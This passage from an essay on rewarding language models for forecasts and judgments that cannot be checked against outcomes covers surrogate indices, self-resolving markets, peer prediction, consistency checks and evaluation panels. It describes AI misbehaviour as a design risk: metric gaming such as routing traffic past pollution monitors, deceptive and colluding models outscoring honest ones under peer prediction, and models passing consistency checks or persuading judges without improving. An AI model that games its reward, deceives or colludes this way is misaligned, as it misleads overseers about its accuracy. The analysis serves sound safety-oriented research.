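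Estimates of long-term effects are worse when they come from observing users instead of from experiments. The music service Pandora varied its number of adverts for 21 months, and many standard methods for estimating the long-term effect from observational data gave biased results, sometimes with the wrong sign. The effect itself can also reverse over time. When Facebook stopped using certain measures of quality, such as one for clickbait, to rank posts for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

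The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, though Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the experiments that run long aren't typical. "Long-term" here means months or a few years, which leaves much less time for something unmeasured to intervene than there is before 2060.

### When a model serves the indicator

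To use the index as a reward, a developer can ask the model how the charge will change lung capacity and penalise the squared difference between its answer and the index's estimate of 1 point. Suppose the true effect is −0.3 and the model has inferred this from reports of damp homes. Its honest answer gets a penalty of 1.69, while a model that multiplies the change in pollution by 0.5 gets no penalty. Training then favours predicting the index over predicting lung capacity, just as snow errors favoured the model that predicted the published count. It may also lead the model to answer questions about health with forecasts of pollution.

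This does limited harm if the model only makes forecasts, because it can't change the air. The risk is greater if the developer rewards the model for recommending policies that improve the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a simpler system of this kind that learned which customers a company should target. The researchers optimised its choices for a surrogate index of 18-month revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue that later came in. The researchers also optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months, but the resulting policy did not detectably beat the company's existing one.

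That system could only choose among customers, but a language model can propose almost anything, including policies that break the link between the indicator and the outcome. One participant in the workshop called this "metric gaming". For example, a company might find that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and so send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the old data would no longer be a good guide to activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues make the same point about adverts. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product.

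A model rewarded for low pollution readings might similarly recommend sending traffic down streets that have no monitor. Using several indicators makes this harder. The developer can also keep one out of the reward, such as hospital admissions for asthma. If pollution readings fall and admissions don't, the model may have found a way to lower only the readings. But admissions are also just an indicator. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. For lung health, this means testing the index on policies from decades ago whose effects researchers have since measured.

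### Scoring the early years of a forecast

Some long-term questions are about when an event will happen, and a developer can score part of the answer before it does. Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters give probabilities for when the city will ban petrol cars from the zone. The developer will score each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the period in which the ban comes. Suppose also that there is no ban by the end of 2030.

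| | Ban in 2027–2030 | Ban in 2031–2040 | Later or never | Best score still possible after 2030 | Final score if the ban comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 10% | 70% | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 30% | 10% | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |

Even without knowing how A divided the later years, we know that her score can't be better than ln 0.8, or −0.22, because she has already lost the 20% she put on the early period. The same limit for B is ln 0.4, or −0.92. These limits can serve as an early reward, because the logarithm splits the final score into two parts:

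ln P(ban in 2035) = ln P(no ban by 2030) + ln P(ban in 2035, given no ban by 2030)

The first part is known in 2030, and the second can only lower the score. (In the table, "in 2035" means in the period that contains 2035.) The method also works for totals that can only grow. Once the city has recorded 3,000 asthma admissions, any probability a forecaster put on a final total below 3,000 has gone to outcomes that can no longer happen.

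Partial scoring also lets a developer train on all 100 of the earlier claims about events before 2036, of which ten had come true by 2026 and ninety were still open. A model that gives each claim a probability *q* of coming true by 2026 earns

10 ln q + 90 ln(1 − q)

which is highest at *q* = 0.10, the share that really did. The developer must include the ten as well as the ninety. If only open claims earned an early reward, the best answer would be that nothing ever happens. The model also mustn't choose its own questions, or it could collect an almost perfect early score by forecasting events that nobody expects before 2090.

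The early reward depends only on the early years. Forecaster A leads in 2030 but loses badly if the ban comes in 2035, because she gave so little probability to a ban in the following decade. A developer who trains on the first part of the score is assuming that skill at five-year forecasts carries over to fifteen-year ones.

### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little evidence on that bet. Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and learned little from them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, and often nobody had planned to check the forecasts. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be to count as "reliable".

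The best evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. The last three columns give average Brier scores.

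| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Always stating that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

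Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years they were more accurate than a method that was given the actual frequency of events in advance. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest.

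These results give some support to the bet. The nuclear specialists were ahead early and stayed ahead, while errors on borders, where specialists had no early lead, grew about 2.5 times as fast. But the nuclear successes all concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, and three countries are weak evidence for a general rule. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A model's five-year record on borders might be of very little use in judging its forecasts about children's lungs.

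### Why forecasts of extinction can't earn a reward for being right

In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We have only one outcome, so we can't tell whether the specialists judged the risk better or were lucky. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters much more for calling something nearly impossible before it happens.

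That works for a limited nuclear war, which would leave people to do the scoring. It doesn't work for human extinction. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2100 is *b* and a model states *p*. Under an ordinary Brier reward that someone always pays, the model would expect

−(1 − b) p² − b (1 − p)²

and would do best by stating *b*. But if humanity dies out, nobody computes the second term. The model's expected reward is only

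−(1 − b) p²

which is highest at *p* = 0, whether the true chance is one in a million or one in two. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, because its severe penalty for missing an extinction is never applied. More data won't help, since every extinction question that anyone ever scores will have resolved "no". Partial scoring won't help either, because everyone who reaches a checkpoint has survived to reach it. A developer should therefore keep these questions out of outcome training, or the model will learn to give them a probability of zero regardless of the evidence.

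Indicators avoid part of the problem, because people would still be around to record them. The best indicator for 2030 in McCaslin and colleagues' study was whether AI systems would shut a substantial share of a country's people out of something like their savings, voting or the internet. A model that forecasts this can be rewarded according to what actually happens.

Someone still has to judge what the result implies about the probability of extinction, and nobody can score that judgment. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% and thought this event would multiply it by about 13, to roughly 3%. A group of experts who were more worried about AI put the risk at 17% and thought the event would roughly double it, to about 32%. If the event happened, the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of about ten, and a developer would have no outcome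 to help choose between them.

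## Scoring answers by comparison with other answers

A developer can score a forecast of extinction, or an explanation of why a shop closed, by comparing it with other answers instead of waiting for an outcome. These can be other forecasters' answers to the same question or the model's own answers to related questions. The score doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe, so it doesn't push forecasts of extinction toward zero. But a model rewarded for matching other answers does best by matching them even when they are wrong.

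### Self-resolving prediction markets

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that instead pays forecasters according to the market's last forecast.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds whatever she knows herself, and states a probability.
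2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability α, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last forecaster becomes the reference forecaster, whose answer stands in for the missing outcome. She has seen every earlier forecast, so she should be the best informed.
4. The last *k* forecasters get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much her forecast improved on the one before it, judged against the reference.

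An organiser who wants about 20 scored forecasters and 5 on the flat fee would set α to 1/25, or 4%.

The market judges each forecast by its negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over the probabilities in the reference forecast. If the reference is *r* and the forecaster says *q*, her score is

S(q) = r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

and her payment is S(q) minus the score of the previous forecast. Suppose she says 0.7 and the reference turns out to be 0.9. Her score is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or −0.44. If the previous forecast was 0.5, which scores −0.69, she earns 0.25.

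| She says | Score against a reference of 0.9 | Payment if the previous forecast was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | −0.35 | 0.35 |

If the previous forecast had been 0.8, she would have lost 0.08 by moving the market away from the reference.

She would have earned the most by saying 0.9, but she has to give her forecast before the reference exists. Her best forecast is the reference she expects on average. If she thinks the market is equally likely to end at 0.5 or 0.9, she should say 0.7.

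### When honesty is the best strategy

When forecasters are honest, each one's answer equals the reference she should expect on average. The last forecaster will know everything that an earlier one revealed, and more. A rational forecaster cannot predict which way further evidence will move her own belief on average, which is the property behind the test for confirmation bias. A forecaster who believes a claim has a probability of 0.7 should therefore expect the reference to average 0.7.

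The danger is that a forecaster can influence the reference answer used to score her. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 0.5, and everyone knows that the next forecaster's evidence will move her estimate to either 0.49 or 0.99. It moves to 0.49. The only person after her knows almost nothing and will roughly repeat her report. If she reports 0.49, she scores −0.693. If she lies and reports 0.99, the reference ends up near 0.99 and she scores about −0.055, because agreeing on a confident forecast scores higher than agreeing on an uncertain one.

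The remedy is to put enough forecasters with evidence of their own after her, so that what they know outweighs her lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a lie can move the reference she should expect:

shift ≤ ¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of later forecasters, η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks when the claim is true and when it is false. If each later forecaster has a clue that is right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.92. It then takes 45 later forecasters to guarantee a shift of at most one percentage point, or 11 if the clues are right 90% of the time.

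The proof that honesty pays also needs five conditions:

- Everyone is rational, cares only about the average payment, and knows that this is true of the others.
- Everyone starts from the same prior and knows it.
- Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Given the truth, one forecaster's evidence carries no information about another's.
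- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is conclusive.

Even then, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody gains by giving a different one, but the market pays nothing to anyone after the first forecaster, because no later forecast improves on the one before it.

The last condition fails for part of the shop question, because the results of the lottery among shopping streets are equally likely whether the charge caused a third of the closures or all of them. For this evidence 1 − δ = 1, so no number of forecasters is enough.

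### Tests with people

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025), Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. He describes two experiments on simpler self-resolving markets, which paid traders the closing price.

In the larger of two experiments on self-resolving markets, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) had online recruits trade with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but so few recruits passed the comprehension check that many may not have noticed any difference. In the other experiment, which had 78 participants, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found that self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary market overall and no better than chance on yes-or-no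 questions.

One real market settled on its own prices by accident. Forsell and colleagues (2019) had psychologists trade on whether well-known studies would replicate in a large project called Many Labs 2. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid the traders according to the final prices, and no trader objected. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly. Lehmann points out that the traders thought they were in an ordinary market when they traded. The result suggests that a good market's price can stand in for an outcome, but it doesn't show that traders would have been as accurate if they had known that only the price mattered.

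The best evidence for paying people to match other forecasters comes from a test of reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. The basic version splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast comes to the other's. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online recruits ten forecasting tasks with known outcomes and randomly assigned them to a flat fee, an ordinary proper score based on outcomes, or reciprocal scoring. According to Lehmann, reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the flat fee and slightly less accurate ones than the proper score, though the second difference wasn't significant. Recruits under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those under the proper score.

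This is encouraging for a developer, with the large qualification that the recruits were predicting superforecasters, whom they had good reason to consider closer to the truth than themselves. Lehmann doubts that the result would carry over to two groups of equals, or to experts who know things that the other group probably won't.

In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters used the method to estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody can check whether they were accurate.

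The choice of reference matters most when well-informed people disagree, as the superforecasters and the more worried experts did about the risk of extinction from AI. A model rewarded for matching either group would learn to give that group's estimate. Reciprocal scoring removes the incentive to answer zero, but the developer still has to choose which group to trust.

Comparison can also substitute for outcomes that are not yet known. Atanasov and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes, and forecasts on open questions against the forecasters' combined forecast. In data from two tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters better than their past record alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But Lehmann notes that the comparison scores by themselves predicted skill very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other.

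### A better-informed reference for a language model

A market has to keep forecasters from misleading its reference. This is easier for a developer, who decides what each model reads. For the shop question, the model in training could get only the newspaper story in which the owner blames the charge. A separate reference model would get the same story plus the shop's accounts and the landlord's letters, and would never see the first model's answer.

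Suppose the newspaper story justifies a probability of 27%, as in the earlier example with a prior of 20%. In 34% of such cases the extra documents raise the reference to 60%, and in the other 66% they lower it to 10%. The reference therefore averages 0.34 × 60 + 0.66 × 10, or 27%. A model rewarded for closeness to the reference, measured by squared distance or cross-entropy, does best on average by giving its honest answer of 27%.

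This works only if the reference has all the information the trained model has. If only the trained model had access to the newspaper story, it would score higher by moving its answer toward what someone who hadn't read the story would say. Lehmann illustrates the same problem with a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

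The developer should also keep the reference model fixed. If the two models learn from each other's answers, they can settle on any answers that are easy for both to predict. The trained model can learn only how this reference reads accounts and letters, so the developer should first test the reference on stand-in questions with known answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

In the methods so far, the reference is supposed to be better informed than the forecaster. Peer prediction removes that requirement by rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.

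Better-informed people can predict less-informed ones more easily than the reverse. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in slides for a talk on the work. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer can guess that many people will say three, but someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

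The method uses three models. Call the first two Alice and Bob. They answer the same question separately, and a third model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how likely Bob was to write his answer, once without seeing Alice's answer and once after seeing it. Alice's score is

ln P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − ln P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, she scores ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.01, she scores −0.69. Every model takes Alice's role with every other model in Bob's. The expert can be far weaker than the models it helps score, because it only has to predict text.

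In the training experiment, the researchers first lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. With an expert of only 135 million parameters, this second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on ratings from a judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

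The same training had little effect on Llama models that had not been spoiled. It seems to have restored answers the model already knew how to give. That is useful against deception, but it isn't evidence that peer prediction can teach a model to judge causes better.

Peer prediction worked best as an evaluation when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored. An AI judge's ratings were worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what Alice wrote, and a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

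The advantage over an ordinary AI judge can reverse with a stronger expert. In one comparison across several small models, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness fell from 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert to −0.16 with a 7-billion one, while the correlation for an ordinary AI judge rose from −0.02 to 0.24. When the researchers paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they combined. A developer would need to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one.

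The correlation between scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. With both averaged by topic, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Explaining why a shop closed is more like history than physics, so I expect peer prediction to be least reliable for claims that never resolve, where it is most needed.

### Shared errors, collusion and prices with no anchor

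Suppose the best reading of the evidence about the shop gives 27%, but every reference model gives too much weight to the word of shop owners and outputs 60%. Under the cross-entropy score, an answer of 27% gets −0.91 and an answer of 60% gets −0.67. Training on this score would move a model away from 27%, the better answer, and toward 60%.

The usual reply is to use many different models. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately the best strategy even when participants have different priors, provided that the pool is large and representative and the differences between priors are bounded. They also tested a mix of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and the small experts still detected deception. But those models were told to lie, and each lie differed from what an honest model would say. Diversity wouldn't help if all the models had learned the same mistake from the same web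 pages, because their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Forecasters can also agree on an answer without believing it. When Gao and colleagues (2014) paid online workers through a simple peer prediction game, the workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than honest ones. A control group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann notes that the game made coordination easy because the workers played many rounds and telling the truth took no effort.

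Language models have shown a similar weakness. The theorems in the 2026 paper cover only the case where one participant deceives and the others are honest. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but when two or three of the four deceived, they scored better than the honest ones. A much smaller expert did better, though its results with three deceivers were mixed. The deceptive copies weren't coordinating, but the researchers had given them all the same instruction to deceive. A flaw in training could have the same effect on every copy of a model.

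Larger and more varied groups make collusion harder, as does hiding who will score whom. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues call such measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions". The market design has one safeguard that doesn't depend on group size. It rewards improvements on the previous forecast, so a group that always gives the same answer earns almost nothing.

Lehmann most sharply criticizes markets that simply pay the closing price. He compares them to a bubble, because the asset has no value apart from what traders will pay for it. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people generally prefer to tell the truth, so the truth is the natural point for them to coordinate on. That may be right about people, but a language model has such a preference only if earlier training gave it one, and further training on the market's reward could remove it.

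A stronger reply is to check some answers against reality. A proper scoring rule stays proper if the organiser applies it only some of the time. Someone who wants honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate can repeat one of them, provided the forecasters can't tell which one it will be. This could also keep a model's answers honest on questions that are expensive to resolve, such as the results of field trials. It can't work in the same way for the shop question, because a capable model can tell that nobody will rerun May 2027 without the charge.

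### Contradictions among a model's own answers

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that the charge closed the shop and, asked separately, a 0.5 probability that it didn't. The two should add up to 1, so we know at least one is wrong without knowing why the shop closed. Lowering each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them consistent and improves the total of their Brier scores, whether or not the charge closed the shop.

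| | Total for 0.6 and 0.5 | Total for 0.55 and 0.45 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge closed the shop | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |
| It didn't | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |

This correction guarantees an improvement even on a question that never resolves, which few methods can do, but the improvement is small and holds only for the two answers taken together. If the charge did close the shop, lowering the first answer from 0.6 to 0.55 made it worse, but the second answer improved by slightly more. The correction also doesn't show whether the probability should have been near 0.55, since answers of 0.1 and 0.9 would be just as consistent.

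*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks of this kind. They measure a contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model sells one ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a claim is false, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, it loses 10 cents whatever happens. The paper uses a logarithmic version of this profit, and a forecaster fails a check when the profit reaches 0.01, which is about the value for the answers of 0.6 and 0.5. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

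They then compared how much several models contradicted themselves with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions track forecasting errors perfectly.

| Check | What should hold | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news | Does always saying 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
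| Paraphrase | The same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Either event | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chain of conditions | The same, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

The last column shows why a developer shouldn't use the negation check alone as a reward. A model that has learned nothing and answers 0.5 to everything passes it, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same model passes six of the other nine checks. It fails the condition check because it answers 0.5 for both events happening together, when its other two answers multiply to 0.25. The three checks it fails have the highest correlations on the news questions, so they are the ones to start with.

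The correlations don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and the study covered few models. Paleka and colleagues tested this more directly with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers without retraining it. The system asks GPT-4o mini a question along with logically related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that would earn the bettor's guaranteed profit, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. This reduced contradictions on the checks used for the correction, and repeating the procedure reduced them further. But it didn't reliably improve results on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

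Training for consistency changes the model instead of adjusting its answers, so it might do better, as it did on conceptual questions in the truth-seeking study. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing checks at random for each question, or training an opponent to look for questions on which the model will contradict itself.

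Either would make it harder for a model to keep giving lazy answers such as 0.5, but a model that consistently predicts what an official inquiry would conclude could still pass every check.

### Mutual predictability

A related method looks for a set of answers that support one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take a collection of unlabelled claims and search for true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from each other. For each claim, they show the model all the other claims with their labels and ask how probable it finds the label they gave this one. They call the result mutual predictability. Leaving out a weighting factor, a set of labels scores

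sum of ln P(label of claim i, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

Suppose 50 shops closed and the evidence about two of them, a bakery and a butcher's, is almost identical. Labelling "the charge closed the bakery" true and "the charge closed the butcher's" false lowers the score, because the other labels give the model no reason to expect a difference. The search changes labels one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The developer can then train the model on the final labels.

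Labelling every claim true would make each label perfectly predictable from the rest, a shortcut much like answering 0.5. The second term, which counts contradictions, rules this out when the collection includes claims that can't all be true, such as two different answers to the same sum. A developer working on the shops would have to add opposing claims deliberately, for example that the charge closed the bakery and that the bakery would have closed anyway.

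On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the correct ones. The method failed when the researchers chose an arbitrary rule, which was to prefer poems that mention the sun. The method finds distinctions that the model already makes. For arithmetic, the distinction between true and false is probably one of them, because the model has seen many worked answers. For the causes of shop closures, the model may just as readily distinguish what the local newspaper would print from what it wouldn't, and labels based on that distinction would also predict one another.

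## Extending the reward to value judgments

Consistency can't settle whether the congestion charge is fair, because people can consistently hold either view. But the question also involves many facts, which a developer can score after separating them from the judgment about how much each one matters.

### Facts and weights

| Part of "Was the charge fair?" | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| What drivers at each income level paid | Resolvable |
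| How the city spent the money | Resolvable |
| How much time the charge saved other travellers | Counterfactual |
| Whether a dollar matters more to a hospital cleaner than to a lawyer | Value judgment |
| Whether drivers owe something to the people whose street they pollute | Value judgment |

Suppose the charge costs 10,000 low-paid drivers $500 each per year, or $5 million in total, and saves 40,000 better-paid travellers time worth $200 each, or $8 million. The gains outweigh the losses only if a dollar lost by a low-paid driver counts less than 1.6 times as much as a dollar gained by a better-paid traveller. A developer can use the methods for counterfactuals to reward a model for estimating the two totals correctly, but the question of whether the weight should be above 1.6 remains. Some people would reject weighing the totals altogether, for example because a cleaner on the night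 shift has no bus to take.

The separation is incomplete. Economists often value saved time by people's wages, which makes a lawyer's ten minutes worth more than a cleaner's. Accepting the $8 million therefore means accepting a view about whose time matters more.

Some words, such as "harm", "cruel", "exploit" and "manipulate", describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call them thick concepts. "The charge harmed the furniture shop" means both that the shop lost money and that the loss counts against the charge. If the shop had lost the same sum to a better shop across the road, many people wouldn't call it harm. A developer could define harm as a 10% fall in yearly sales so that the claim resolves, but a model trained on it would learn about sales rather than harm. A safer rule is to have two people label each claim, and to class it as a value judgment if they agree on every figure but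 still disagree about the word.

### Predicting what a panel would conclude

The main way to score the remainder is to ask the model to forecast somebody's verdict. The question has to name the panel and its procedure. For example, twelve residents chosen by lot might read the same file, hear from three drivers and three people who live on the main road, discuss the matter for two days, and vote in secret. The claim "At least seven of them will call the charge fair" then resolves when the votes are counted.

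Panels are expensive, so the developer convenes them for only a random sample of questions, say 50 out of 1,000. Each question then has a 1 in 20 chance of being judged, so multiplying each judged score by 20 and counting the other 950 as zero keeps the expected average reward the same. In the table, the model's Brier rewards average −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions.

| | Panels judge all 1,000 | Panels judge 50, weighted by 20 |
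|---|---|---|
| Expected average reward | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reward on a question where the forecast scores −0.20 | −0.20 | −4 with a 5% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.006 | 0.028 |

The variance of the average is 20 times as large, so it could easily come out at −0.17 or −0.23.

The weight matters less in training than in reporting. Many algorithms rescale the differences between attempts at the same question, which cancels the weight of 20 if one verdict scores all the attempts. The weight does matter if the developer sends contested questions to a panel more often. If 200 contested questions each have a 20% chance of being judged and the other 800 questions each have a 1.25% chance, there are still about 50 panels, but the weights should be 5 for the contested questions and 80 for the rest.

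Random sampling also helps less with models than with people. Human forecasters who don't know which 50 of the 1,000 questions will count have a reason to work hard on all of them. A model learns only from the 50 that a panel judges, though these are representative of the rest because the sample is random.

Gooen (2018) described the general scheme in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*. In his example, people predict the scores a trusted reviewer would give to 100 research papers, and she then reviews ten of them, chosen at random. She can spend 40 hours on each of the ten in the time it would take to spend 4 hours on each of the 100. Gooen also suggests letting forecasters write up their arguments for her, but warns that this could bias her. In outcome training, it would again let the model persuade its judges, so the panel should never see the model's reasoning.

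*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports a trial of the idea, with mixed results. Forecasters predicted the conclusions of a researcher called Elizabeth. Money and time spent on forecasters from the organisers' network returned 72% as much as the same resources spent on Elizabeth directly. Crowdworkers had a negative return because their predictions tended to be less accurate than her initial guesses. A model's forecasts cost far less than a person's, but they too are useful only if they are more accurate than the evaluator's first guess.

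The panel may not need to know more than the forecasters. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues that if forecasts are calibrated, extra research by the evaluator won't change the verdict on average and only makes the forecasters' scores more random. Evaluators then mainly need to absorb what the forecasters knew and correct any miscalibration. For a developer, this means giving the panel everything the model read and using any remaining resources for more panels instead of longer files.

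### Councils for questions that don't resolve cleanly

Forecasters of AI progress have tried something similar. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a group of volunteer AI researchers who would vote on questions that no published source could settle, including counterfactual ones. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a program would teach itself to play Othello at a superhuman level by 2020. If nobody built the program, the prediction would count as false, even though the technology to build it had arrived. The council could instead judge whether someone could have built it.

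It also planned to accept valuation questions, such as how plausible a research programme will seem to a particular evaluator in three years. Its organisers recognised that this works only if the evaluator's opinion reflects something real and is harder to predict from the evaluator's quirks than from the merits of the research. Likewise, if a model can forecast the residents' panel's vote from the members' ages and car ownership, it can earn the reward without learning anything about fairness.

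Metaculus' *Self resolving question methods* proposes using a panel mostly to deter forecasters from agreeing on an arbitrary answer. Forecasters first predict without seeing each other's answers and then with the group's forecast visible. The question resolves no if the group ends at 2% or below, and yes if it ends at 98% or above. Otherwise it goes to the panel of three people, who must be unanimous. Even when the group has converged, there is about a 10% chance that the panel decides. The unanimity rule is a problem for value judgments because a split panel leaves the question ambiguous, and a developer who dropped ambiguous questions would train only on those about which nearly everyone agrees.

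### Rewarding an answer against a checklist

A forecast of a vote contains no reasons, and someone who asks whether the charge was fair usually wants them. Developers increasingly score whole answers with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should do. A language model decides which items the answer meets, and the reward is

R = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

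In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A rubric for the congestion charge might look like this.

| Item | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| States what low-paid drivers pay as a share of income | 1.0 | Yes |
| States who gained time or cleaner air | 1.0 | Yes |
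| Explains how different weights change the verdict | 0.7 | No |
| Compares the charge with another policy | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids invented figures | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer scores 3.2 out of 3.9, or 0.82, and would score the same whether it called the charge fair or unfair. Like the coverage reward in the truth-seeking study, this rubric rewards thoroughness without determining which conclusion is right. The developer could add an item requiring the answer to conclude that the charge is fair, but then the rubric's writer would have decided the question.

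Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Language models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up fixed weights. Compared with a model trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric, this version had a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test whose questions have correct answers.

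In a further comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

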